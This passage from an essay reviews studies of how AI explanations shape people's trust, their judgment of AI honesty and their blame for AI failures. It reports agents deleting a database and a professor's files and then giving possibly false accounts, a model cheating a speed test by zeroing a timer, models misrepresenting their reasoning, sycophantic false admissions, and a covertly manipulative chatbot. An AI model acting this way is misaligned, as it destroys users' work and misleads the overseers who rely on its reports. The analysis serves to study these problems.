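Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, so they did produce overreliance. The increase was larger for right answers, which left people slightly more accurate overall (47.7% correct, against 44.5% with the bare answer). People did better still with sources, at 52.6%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Agreement with wrong answers is high in every row partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions where the wrong answer sounds plausible.

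Two other measurements are more worrying than the agreement rates. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well Theta had justified its answer at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so judging the quality of the argument didn't help them spot mistakes. When Theta was wrong, an explanation also cut the share who would have asked a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%, and in ordinary use such a question is one of the easier ways to discover a mistake.

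Kim and colleagues suggest that readers who lack the time or expertise to check an explanation judge it by surface features such as fluency. That is plausible, but neither experiment isolates length or fluency, because a longer explanation also contains more argument. To find out how much of the effect comes from style, researchers would have to pad an explanation with words that add nothing, or rewrite it clumsily without changing its content.

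### The appearance of reasoning

A reasoning trace might also impress readers because it looks like a record of careful work. Kambhampati's group, which warns against reading traces as thought, tested how they affect readers in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to check the answer. Each judged whether DeepSeek's R1 model had correctly answered eight problems from the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology, such as finding the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

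The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only R1's answer. Each of the other groups also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards on request.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgments |
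|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues found that people who saw a trace accepted right answers nearly 15 points more often and accepted wrong answers no more often. This result doesn't match their abstract, where they call both traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative" and write that they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct.

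The paper also reports precision P, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall R, the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half of the answers were wrong, people accepted wrong ones at a rate of R(1 − P)/P. By this calculation, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 53% without the trace to 55% with it, while acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to 76%. These rates differ slightly from those in the table, but in both sets most of the additional answers people accepted were right.

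Palod and colleagues also write that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation.

However, the sample is too small to rule out that traces make people accept more wrong answers. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. I made a rough calculation from the published rates, ignoring that each person made several judgments. The trace's effect on acceptance could be anywhere from −14 to +14 points for wrong answers and from about +2 to +28 points for right answers.

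The paper's later statistical analyses don't settle the question either, because they compare every other group with the people who saw both sides and never compare trace readers with people who saw only the answer. In these analyses, trace readers judged about as accurately as people who saw both sides (an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference), which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that only the two-sided format helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

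The evidence against one-sided arguments is somewhat better. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high when people saw only an argument for that answer as when they saw arguments on both sides (95% interval 1.11 to 2.70). Designers therefore have a reason to consider showing both sides, but this doesn't show that a one-sided argument is worse than no explanation. The difference between those two conditions, 58.0% against 54.2%, is well within the margin of error.

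After each problem, Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 43.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct, compared with 55.8% when they found it helpful. Finding a trace unhelpful may therefore be a useful warning that the answer is wrong. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

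People who said they could not solve a problem judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a trace and 46.7% without one. People who said they knew the solution immediately judged 63.6% correctly with a trace and 80.0% without one. The groups are small, but the results suggest that a trace can help people judge answers to problems they can't solve and may make them less accurate when they already know the solution.

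Readers can also check an explanation for mistakes. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behavior in it was morally acceptable, and the AI's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered others by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding a detail found in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

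| Explanation | Said it contained an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Showing reasoning doesn't always improve a system's image. Explanations with visible mistakes made people trust the system less, but only if they noticed a mistake. Those who did rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who didn't rated it at 3.12, about the same as people who had read an intact explanation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show why people missed the mistakes. Some may have read less critically because they already agreed with the verdict.

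Most people failed to notice missing steps, which were also the most common fault in real explanations. Park and colleagues found omissions in roughly 56 to 68% of the explanations that six models wrote for 200 such situations. The models in the hint experiments also failed to mention a professor's opinion that had changed their answer. That kind of omission is probably even harder for a reader to notice, because the argument can be complete without the hint.

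People usually agree with a wrong answer even when its explanation obviously contradicts itself. In the study by Kim and colleagues, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Two other explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves in similar ways. People agreed with these three wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, and because there were only three, part of the difference may come from the questions themselves. If newer models contradicted themselves less often but still made mistakes, readers would also have this clue less often.

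### Wording about beliefs and goals

Critics of reason explanations have to show that words such as "I believed" and "I wanted" make an agent seem more capable than the same information given without them. None of the experiments above tested this, since the researchers varied the length, content or certainty of an explanation but not its use of mental language.

Steyvers and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of a model reporting its own beliefs. They had models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and the phrase strongly affected how likely people thought the answer was to be right. This shows that people respond to stated certainty. But every version was in the first person, so "the answer is certainly A" might have had the same effect.

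This responsiveness can be useful. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers were no more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

Park and colleagues varied how certain the explanations sounded, mostly with impersonal phrases such as "it is evident that" for confidence and "might" or "perhaps" for doubt. Trust averaged 2.70 with both confident and neutral wording, and confident wording made little difference to agreement. However, it reduced the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%. These averages appear to include the intact explanations, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

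These two studies differ in too many ways to show that certainty has more influence when a model expresses it in the first person. One asked people for the probability that a factual answer was correct. The other asked how much they trusted a system that makes moral judgments, a subject on which people have their own views.

There is some older evidence that people overrate agents even when the agents don't use mental language. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account of the experiment with three robots, in which viewers put unwarranted faith in the one that displayed only numbers. The robot that justified its moves did so like a person thinking aloud, which makes it the closest example in these studies of an agent giving reasons for its actions.

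People with a background in AI were more inclined to overtrust the numbers than people without one, so technical training evidently doesn't protect people from overrating an agent. However, the study measured people's impressions of the robots and didn't require anyone to rely on one.

The experiments by Winikoff and by Gyevnar and colleagues also give the critics little support, because citing wants or purposes raised trust little or not at all in both. Neither experiment measured how often people expected the agent to succeed, so there could still be a modest effect on judged competence. So far, there is better evidence that length and visible reasoning cause overrating than that talk of beliefs and goals does.

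### From answers to actions

ChatGPT's explanation of a population figure is an argument meant to show that the figure is correct, and a reader can in principle check it. An agent that says "I deleted the volume because I believed it was only used for testing" is instead reporting what led to its action. That report could be completely true even if the deletion was a disaster, so a reader can accept it without concluding that the agent acted well.

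Readers often treat a justification for an answer as an account of how the model reached it, so results on answers are also relevant to agents' accounts of their reasons. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine took its justifications as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three others, all knowledgeable about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

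The helpfulness ratings that Palod and colleagues collected support the same conclusion. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual trace. But a different model had written that argument, with instructions to explain why the answer was right. If people believe that another model's argument shows how R1 reached its answer, they will probably treat an agent's first-person account of its own action the same way.

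The timing of the explanation also matters. In these experiments, people read an explanation while deciding whether to accept an answer. A programmer is in a similar position when a coding agent proposes a command, gives a reason for it and waits for approval. She can follow the reason but may not have time to check what the command will affect, so the results probably apply to her fairly well. But Crane read his agent's account after the database was gone, when the agent's mistake was already obvious. None of these studies tested whether an articulate apology restores people's confidence in an agent's ability after a visible failure.

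Another difference is how often the system fails. Both Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong so that they would have enough errors to study. A strong model doing routine work fails far less often, so rejecting good work can become the more common mistake. If a model was right 97% of the time and people accepted its answers at the rates Palod and colleagues found, showing them a trace would raise the share of correct judgments from 60% to 74%. Almost all of the remaining mistakes would be rejections of right answers. In practice, people who knew how good the model was would accept more of its answers with or without a trace.

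That calculation favors explanations only if all mistakes are about equally harmful, as they are for trivia questions. When an agent has access to live data, one harmful command can do more damage than hundreds of needless refusals, so the acceptance rate for bad proposals matters much more than overall accuracy. For traces, it is also the rate these experiments measured least precisely.

Participants also spent little time with each system. People who work with an agent for months see many of its results and can correct their first impressions, but after a long run of successes they may stop reading the agent's reasons.

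A more direct test would have programmers approve or refuse commands that an agent proposes in a copy of a real system. One group would see only the commands, a second would also see the agent's reason for each, and a third would see each command with a mechanistic note as long as the reason, about, for example, which file the credentials came from and what they give access to. Researchers could then count the harmful commands each group approved and the harmless ones it refused.

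## Do explanations lead people to misjudge an agent's honesty and intentions?

A user who overrates an agent's ability may accept bad work from it. If she also overrates its honesty, she may stop checking what it tells her about that work. People can also make the opposite mistake and suspect a hidden motive when the agent's behavior comes only from a script or a bug.

### Are machines too simple to deceive?

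An agent's stated reasons help people predict its behavior only if the agent is truthful. Zerilli thinks people can safely assume good faith in the machines he discusses, because these systems are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. He contrasts them with a parole officer who has an undisclosed connection to a prisoner. The officer may believe that the prisoner will reoffend and recommend release anyway, so anyone who knows only the officer's beliefs will predict the wrong decision. A network that scores prisoners has no personal connections that could lead it to do this.

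He limits this claim to supervised classifiers like the parole scorer. The assumption is sensible for them, partly because a classifier doesn't describe its own conduct, and engineers usually produce the explanation with a separate technique. A language-model agent writes its own account, and training can reward it for accounts that people like, true or not. In the system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that some of the model's answers misrepresented its reasoning or actions. A company can also give an agent an aim that its users don't know about.

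Zerilli's assumption of good faith isn't justified even if a model playing a character has no real intention to deceive. His argument depends on stated reasons matching behavior, and a false report misleads an observer whether or not anything intended it to. His standard, that an agent's reasons should predict behavior at least as well as human officials' reasons do, still applies. But without the assumption of good faith, someone has to test whether a particular agent meets it.

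Many people seem to share Zerilli's assumption. According to *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people suspect fewer ulterior motives when an AI enforces moral rules than when a human does. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), 28 people considered an AI that made increasingly fantastical vacation suggestions. Fifteen called this bad behavior, but they most often described it as an unintentional error, not a lie. That judgment is reasonable for vacation suggestions, but it would be less safe for an agent that falsely says it ran a test, because such errors tend to make the agent's work look better than it is.

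### Measuring good-faith trust

To find out whether an explanation changes how honest an agent seems, researchers have to measure perceived honesty separately from perceived capability. Malle and colleagues recommend a questionnaire that does this, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (*MDMT*; Ullman and Malle, 2019). Its 16 adjectives and short phrases are sorted into four groups of four. The "reliable" and "capable" groups measure capacity trust, which corresponds to competence trust, and the "ethical" and "sincere" groups measure moral trust. The sincere group consists of "sincere", "genuine", "candid" and "authentic", and the ethical group includes "principled" and "has integrity".

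Moral trust is close to good-faith trust, but the items in the 2019 version cover honesty and principles more directly than whether the agent means well by the user. An adviser could be candid and principled without caring much about the person asking. The second version adds a group of items on benevolence. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) also notes that the paper presenting the 16-item scale reports no test of its validity, meaning whether the items measure what they are supposed to.

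The distinction matters because a single trust score can hide a change in one kind of trust. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users a page with an AI assistant beside a post. Some saw only the assistant's output, and others also saw a panel headed "Why this analysis", which briefly explained why the assistant had produced it. The panel had no reliable effect on how intelligent, able, principled or benevolent people thought the assistant was. This is the most direct test here of whether a short rationale makes people trust an agent's good faith, but the panel did not include a first-person account of what the assistant wanted.

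Mao and colleagues also found that people who saw the assistant as more personlike rated it as more benevolent. After accounting for perceived intelligence, they found no reliable link between seeing it as personlike and ratings of its ability or integrity. They measured these opinions at the same time, so the direction of influence is unclear. If phrases like "I wanted" and "I'm sorry" do make an agent seem more like a person, researchers should look for an effect on whether people think it cares about the user.

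### Why a generous robot looks suspicious

Phantom costs are the hidden motives and risks that people imagine when an offer seems too generous and has no adequate explanation. In earlier experiments, people avoided a suspiciously cheap flight because they worried about problems such as an unsafe aircraft. They were more willing to buy the ticket if they learned that the seats were uncomfortable, because that explained the low price.

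Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (human-robot interaction), tested whether an explanation has to suit the agent that gives it. They analyzed answers from 292 Americans who had read about a stranger offering them a cookie. The stranger was either a person or Nao, a small humanoid robot, and explained that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. In half the cases, the stranger also offered to pay the participant $2 to eat one. Participants decided whether to eat the cookie, then rated the stranger's intentions, how plausible it was that such a stranger had just eaten cookies with friends, and how much they trusted the stranger.

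On a seven-point scale, people rated the story's plausibility at 5.45 for the human and 2.75 for the robot. Those who found it more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions, trusted the stranger more and were more likely to eat the cookie. But Lebrun and colleagues did not vary plausibility independently of the agent, so they can't show that it caused these differences. People who were already suspicious of the robot may have been more likely to call its story implausible.

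It is also uncertain how strongly plausibility is linked to acceptance. Lebrun and colleagues report that each extra point of plausibility made people 7.68 times more likely to eat the cookie, but they also found that the link differed between the human and the robot. Their coefficients appear to give an odds ratio of 7.68 for the human and only about 1.5 for the robot. Yet in their analysis of suspicion, they write that plausibility mattered more for the robot.

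The researchers expected plausibility to affect moral trust more than trust in performance, since a hidden motive is little evidence of a lack of skill, but plausibility was linked to both about equally. The eight trust items were so closely correlated (0.955 on an index where 1 is the maximum) that participants may have been giving one general verdict on the stranger. Separate scales for competence and good faith don't guarantee that people will judge the two separately after such a brief encounter.

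Some of the suspicion was warranted. Robots don't eat cookies, so a listener who trusted Nao less after hearing its story had noticed a false statement. Inferring a bad motive from that statement is questionable, because a harmless programmer may simply have given the robot a line written for a person. Listeners can also be too trusting. The experiment measured whether the story was believable, not whether it was true. A false but believable story would presumably have aroused less suspicion, which an agent's designers could exploit.

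### Does looking human make it worse?

Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, gave 664 people a similar scenario with six agents. Five were robots, ranging from the machine-like Jibo to Geminoid, a close copy of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, and the sixth was Ishiguro himself. The agent called out to a driver and pointed to a free parking space. For half of the participants, the agent also offered $10 to park there.

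Adding the money raised average suspicion from 3.10 to 4.55 on a seven-point scale. It also made people less likely to park. Lebrun and colleagues estimate that acceptance fell by about 17 percentage points overall, with suspicion lowering it by 28 points and the money's remaining effect raising it by 11.

Participants also explained in their own words why the agent had made the offer. When a robot offered only the space, they more often mentioned its programming or its job. When it added $10, they more often mentioned what it wanted or intended. The odd, unexplained offer made people look for a motive, whereas some defenders of the intentional stance advise people to think about mechanisms when a robot behaves strangely. A designer who leaves out explanations so that people won't attribute too much intention to a robot may therefore lead them to attribute more.

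The agents that looked most human aroused the most suspicion. Suspicion was 4.79 for Ishiguro, 4.08 for Geminoid and lower for the other four robots, which didn't differ reliably from each other. But people who gave an agent a higher overall score for human-likeness suspected it less, the opposite of what Lebrun and colleagues had predicted.

The questionnaire probably explains much of this conflict. Its overall score for human-likeness goes up if people call the agent "trustworthy" or "friendly" and goes down if they call it "creepy". People who think an agent is trustworthy will naturally suspect it less. When the researchers analyzed the parts of the score separately, participants were more suspicious if the agent seemed more disturbing and, slightly, if it seemed more alive. They were less suspicious if it seemed more sociable or more rational or intentional. Participants gave these ratings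 after hearing the offer, so their suspicion may have influenced the ratings as well as the reverse.

Some participants thought that a person was secretly controlling the robot. Their suspicion of that person rose by nearly the same amount as their suspicion of the robot. Suspecting the people behind an agent may be sensible when the agent is commercial, since the company can have ulterior motives even if the agent has none.

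### Revealing a hidden aim

Suspicion is useful when an agent does have a hidden aim. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some of them used an interface called DISARM, which labeled manipulative tactics such as flattery, highlighted the wording involved, and described the incentive each tactic might serve.

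People who saw these disclosures of what the manipulative chatbot was doing moved 78% less toward the belief it was promoting. People who saw no disclosures thought better of its intentions, rating them 5.02 on average, compared with 3.51 among those who saw the disclosures.

This result supports the defenders of reason explanations. An account of what the chatbot was trying to achieve made people's view of it more accurate and made them harder to manipulate. But the account came from a separate tool, and the researchers knew the objective because they had set it. The chatbot would be unlikely to mention that objective when explaining its own advice. DISARM also combined the stated incentive with warnings and highlighted text, so the experiment doesn't show how much the incentive contributed. Nor does it show whether the labels make people distrust honest advice, because everyone talked to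 a manipulative chatbot. To test that, researchers would need to put the labels on an honest chatbot that had been wrongly flagged.

### Explaining a mistake

An explanation can also repair trust after something goes wrong. Papagni and several colleagues tested this in an experiment reported in *Explainable artificial agents* (Papagni, 2022) and later in *Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024). On each of seven working days, 171 people studied a text about technology and took a five-question quiz on it. A program called PLANT recommended which parts of the text to concentrate on. On the fourth day, it gave about half of the participants a bad recommendation. Some of these people received an explanation that one of PLANT's algorithms had been inaccurate, and the others received none.

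After each quiz, participants rated how well PLANT worked on a scale up to 100%. The table shows the average ratings around the day of the mistake.

| Group | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake, explanations available | 89.9 | 86.6 | 89.3 |
| No mistake, no explanations | 86.6 | 83.6 | 85.7 |
| Mistake on day 4, explained | 83.9 | 73.8 | 84.6 |
| Mistake on day 4, not explained | 84.6 | 75.2 | 79.9 |

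Trust rose by 10.7 points the next day in the group that received an explanation and by 4.7 points in the group that didn't. The explanation may have helped, but this is weak evidence that it did. Papagni and his colleagues compared the two groups directly on day 5 and found a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.31). They still concluded that explaining the mistake had restored trust faster, since only the larger rise was statistically significant, but a significant rise and a nonsignificant one may not differ reliably from each other.

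These daily ratings mostly concern competence. The researchers measured moral trust only once, at the end of the week, and found no reliable difference among the four groups (p = 0.58). Among people who had seen a mistake, those who received an explanation rated PLANT's sincerity at 3.94 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for those who didn't. In interviews, some participants said they were forgiving because the system was automated. Others wanted explanations to be available even if they never read them. An agent might therefore gain a reputation for openness by offering explanations that nobody has checked.

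Participants also gave PLANT almost 4 out of 5 for sincerity when its explanation was false. The explanation blamed an inaccurate algorithm, but the program had no language algorithms. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, including the mistake, and told participants this only after the study. Until then, participants had no way of knowing that the explanation was false, and most people who read an agent's account of its own failure have no way of knowing whether it is true.

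Papagni's experiment used a mechanistic explanation, so it can't show whether "I misjudged which parts mattered, and I'm sorry" would have repaired trust better. That apology would also suggest that the agent had feelings about its mistake, and people may respond differently to an agent's apparent feelings than to its apparent intelligence.

### Seeming intelligent and seeming to feel

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The answers fell into two groups, intelligence, which included knowing, considering, deciding and reasoning, and experience, which included happiness, fear, guilt and resentment. On a scale from 1 to 100, ChatGPT averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

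The same people also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. This advice came from earlier participants and was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as people's first answers. When the advice contradicted them, people switched 58.3% of the time, and on average their final answers were no more accurate than their first.

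People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent followed its advice more often, while those who thought it was more capable of feeling followed it somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, at least on a factual question. They think the pattern might differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where an adviser without feelings could seem less useful.

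People who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take its advice (a correlation of −0.10). Their choices suggest that believing in machine consciousness doesn't lead to overreliance, although a survey question about trust alone would have suggested that it does.

In an agent's account of its reasons, "I considered the options and decided" uses words from the intelligence group, while an apology suggests guilt, which belongs to the experience group. If the finding applies to such language, critics may have more to fear from an agent that describes its deliberations than from one that apologizes profusely. This is only a hypothesis, because Colombatto and colleagues measured opinions that people already held and didn't vary what ChatGPT said about itself. They also didn't ask whether people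 thought ChatGPT was honest, and someone can take advice from a source she considers clever without thinking that it is acting in her interests.

### When is an admission evidence?

People tend to believe a confession because confessing usually harms the speaker. An employee who says she deleted a database may lose her job, so she has little reason to say it unless it's true. An agent faces no such penalty, and its training may have rewarded agreeing with accusations. Smith and colleagues note that training on people's preferences can inadvertently favor agreeable answers.

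Leading questions make this worse. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues told chatbots that their answers didn't seem right and asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even if it had also admitted every real mistake, an admission would have been only 1.02 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a correct one (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.98), which makes it almost worthless as evidence of a mistake. Claude 1.3 is a very old model, and newer ones may be better at keeping to correct answers when challenged. But anyone who relies on an agent's admissions needs to know how often it admits to things it didn't do.

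The wording of the question therefore matters. A user who asks "Why did you ignore the rule?" tells the agent that it ignored a rule and invites it to supply a motive, while one who says "List what you did and which instructions applied" does neither. In the PocketOS case the deletion was beyond doubt, so Crane learned nothing new from the agent's admission of it. An accurate account of what the agent had believed and decided would have been informative, but those were the parts of the reply that a "why" question was most likely to prompt it to invent.

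OpenAI has tried to make admissions informative by training for them. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 answer a request as usual and then write a separate report, called a confession. The report covers the instructions the model was given, whether it followed them, and anything it was unsure about. During training, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated isn't penalized for admitting it. In one test, researchers asked for code that ran impossibly fast. The model cheated by setting the timer to zero, then reported this in its confession.

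A human confession is credible because the person has something to lose by confessing. This method of training a model to confess removes that penalty and rewards accuracy directly. It depends on honesty being the easiest way to earn the reward. If fooling whatever grades the confessions were easier, training would teach the model to do that instead.

OpenAI tested the method in situations designed to provoke bad behavior, including cheating on tasks, making things up and scheming. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, but it is easy to mistake for the chance that the model will hide a violation. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have hidden 22% of its violations (4.4/20), compared with about 9% if it broke them in half of all cases.

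A reader also needs to know how often the model confesses to violations it didn't commit. Suppose it breaks its instructions in 20% of cases, confesses to 78% of those violations, and falsely confesses in 5% of the other cases. A confession would then be 15.6 times as likely after a violation as without one. Seeing a confession would raise the probability of a violation from 20% to about 80%, and seeing none would lower it to about 5%. Such confessions would be far more useful than the apologies in the earlier invented example, which barely changed the odds.

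Training improved the honesty of confessions only modestly, and OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept. Confessing doesn't undo a violation, and a model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. For example, an agent that mistook a live database for a test copy couldn't confess the error until someone pointed it out.

These confessions also deal more with what an agent did than with why. A grader can check "I set the timer to zero" against the code, but "I did it because I wanted to finish quickly" is much harder to check, since several motives could produce the same code. Models can also leave out the cues that influenced them without writing anything false. A trained confession may therefore become good evidence that an agent broke a rule well before it becomes good evidence of the agent's motives.

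## Who is blamed when an agent is said to have acted for reasons

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. "You're right to be angry," the agent wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions, and published the story as a warning.

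The agent attributes the deletion to "my own carelessness." But Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the cause could have been a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools, or permissions broader than anyone intended. Whoever wrote the tools would be responsible for a bug, and whoever set the permissions, possibly Baude himself, would be responsible for making them too broad. A reader who accepts the agent's explanation may never check which of these was the cause.

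Critics worry that reason explanations often make an agent look like the author of its act. People would then blame the agent, and as a result put less blame on those who built, deployed or directed it. Any of these steps could fail. For example, people might see the agent as the author without blaming it, or blame it without blaming anyone else less.

### What an agent takes on when it accepts blame

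An agent loses nothing by accepting blame, since it has no money and nobody can sue it. The blog post *Bad Vibes* (2026) argues that the PocketOS agent could not confess, any more than a beetle walking on a keyboard could.

Blaming a machine can still serve a purpose. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) summarizes several philosophical accounts of blame. For T. M. Scanlon, blaming someone means changing your relationship with them, which Baude could do by refusing Claude access to his files. For David Shoemaker, blame signals the blamer's commitment to certain norms, as Baude's public warning may have done. It doesn't matter in either case whether the agent accepts the blame.

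Compensation is different, because someone has to pay it. *Who is responsible?* (2025) warns that blaming a robot, which cannot be held responsible, makes it harder to identify the people who should be. An agent that offers to take the blame could make this worse.

### How much people blame an autonomous agent

People sometimes blame an AI system more than the person using it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), 50 people read about Henry Brown, a user who tells a popular AI to "generate money quickly". The AI considers several options, decides that hacking bank accounts is best, and causes millions of dollars in losses. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI at 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, compared with 42 and 45 for Brown.

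In another experiment, with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied how much of the plan came from Brown. The table gives the average blame ratings.

| What Brown did | Blame for the AI | Blame for Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the AI to hack the bank | 47 | 87 |
| Asked the AI to make money quickly | 74 | 50 |
| Only told the AI that he wanted money for a political campaign | 73 | 49 |

When Brown ordered the crime, he received most of the blame, although the AI did the hacking. The AI received most of the blame when it chose the crime itself. In the last version, the AI also had a goal of its own, since it had worked out that money would bring influence. This made its reasons more sinister but didn't increase the blame it received.

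People still expected more of a human. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the bank. The person got a blame rating of about 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had done the same thing. The AI that gave the innocent instruction got only 26, about half of what Brown got for giving it. So people were less inclined to hold an AI responsible for what a person did than to hold Brown partly responsible for what his AI did.

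These results show that people blame an agent they see as acting on its own. The evidence is mixed on whether this reduces the blame placed on others. Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the security tests, and the AI chose the hacking itself. The AI's blame differed between these versions, but the developer's did not. That counts against the idea that an agent's autonomy reduces its developer's blame, although the developer's conduct also differed between the versions and may have affected the result.

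Adding the developer hardly changed ratings of the AI, but it reduced ratings of Brown, most clearly when he had made only the innocent request. This happened even though the new version of that story said he had left the AI unsupervised. People seem to have moved responsibility from Brown to the developer.

Participants also blamed Brown less in the final experiment, where Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. Blame for his innocent request fell from 50 to 28, although he had done nothing different. These participants were recruited separately and were about eight years older on average, which may explain some of the drop. Still, the result suggests that how someone describes a machine can affect how much people blame its user.

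### Where the blame goes when the agent cannot bear it

In American law, an AI system is not a legal person, so a court cannot assign it part of the fault, and it cannot be a defendant or compensate a victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with the AI's share of the fault when they learn this.

They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree as mock jurors. Each juror judged two of four accidents involving a fictional AI called GenAIZ, and each accident cost the victim $100,000. In one, a restaurant owner gives GenAIZ the password to a server he shares with a neighbor's electronics store and asks it to fix his slow website. GenAIZ finds the server full, assumes that order data more than a week old is irrelevant, and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belongs to the neighbor, who had ignored two emails recommending backups.

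The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI, and the company that had built the AI and offered it to the public. Of the 190 jurors whose answers on both accidents passed a comprehension check, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one accident. One juror gave it 65% of the fault for the lost orders because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and gave the company no separate blame. The critics fear verdicts like this one, but it was not typical, since three quarters of the individual verdicts gave the AI no fault.

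Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI could not bear fault, and had them divide the fault again among the other three parties. They call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user rather than the deployer.

One juror gave verdicts on an accident in which an author emails his unpublished novel to a friend, who uploads it to GenAIZ for feedback. The company trains the AI on the upload, strangers get the AI to reproduce long excerpts, and the author loses his book deal.

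| Share of the fault (%) | Author | Company | Friend | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror's first verdict | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the company took the AI's whole share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| If the other shares grew in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Juror's second verdict | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Absolute leakage is the increase in the combined share of the victim and the user. The author's share rose by 15 points and the friend's by 10, a total of 25. The AI had only 15 points to pass on, so the other 10 came from the company's original share.

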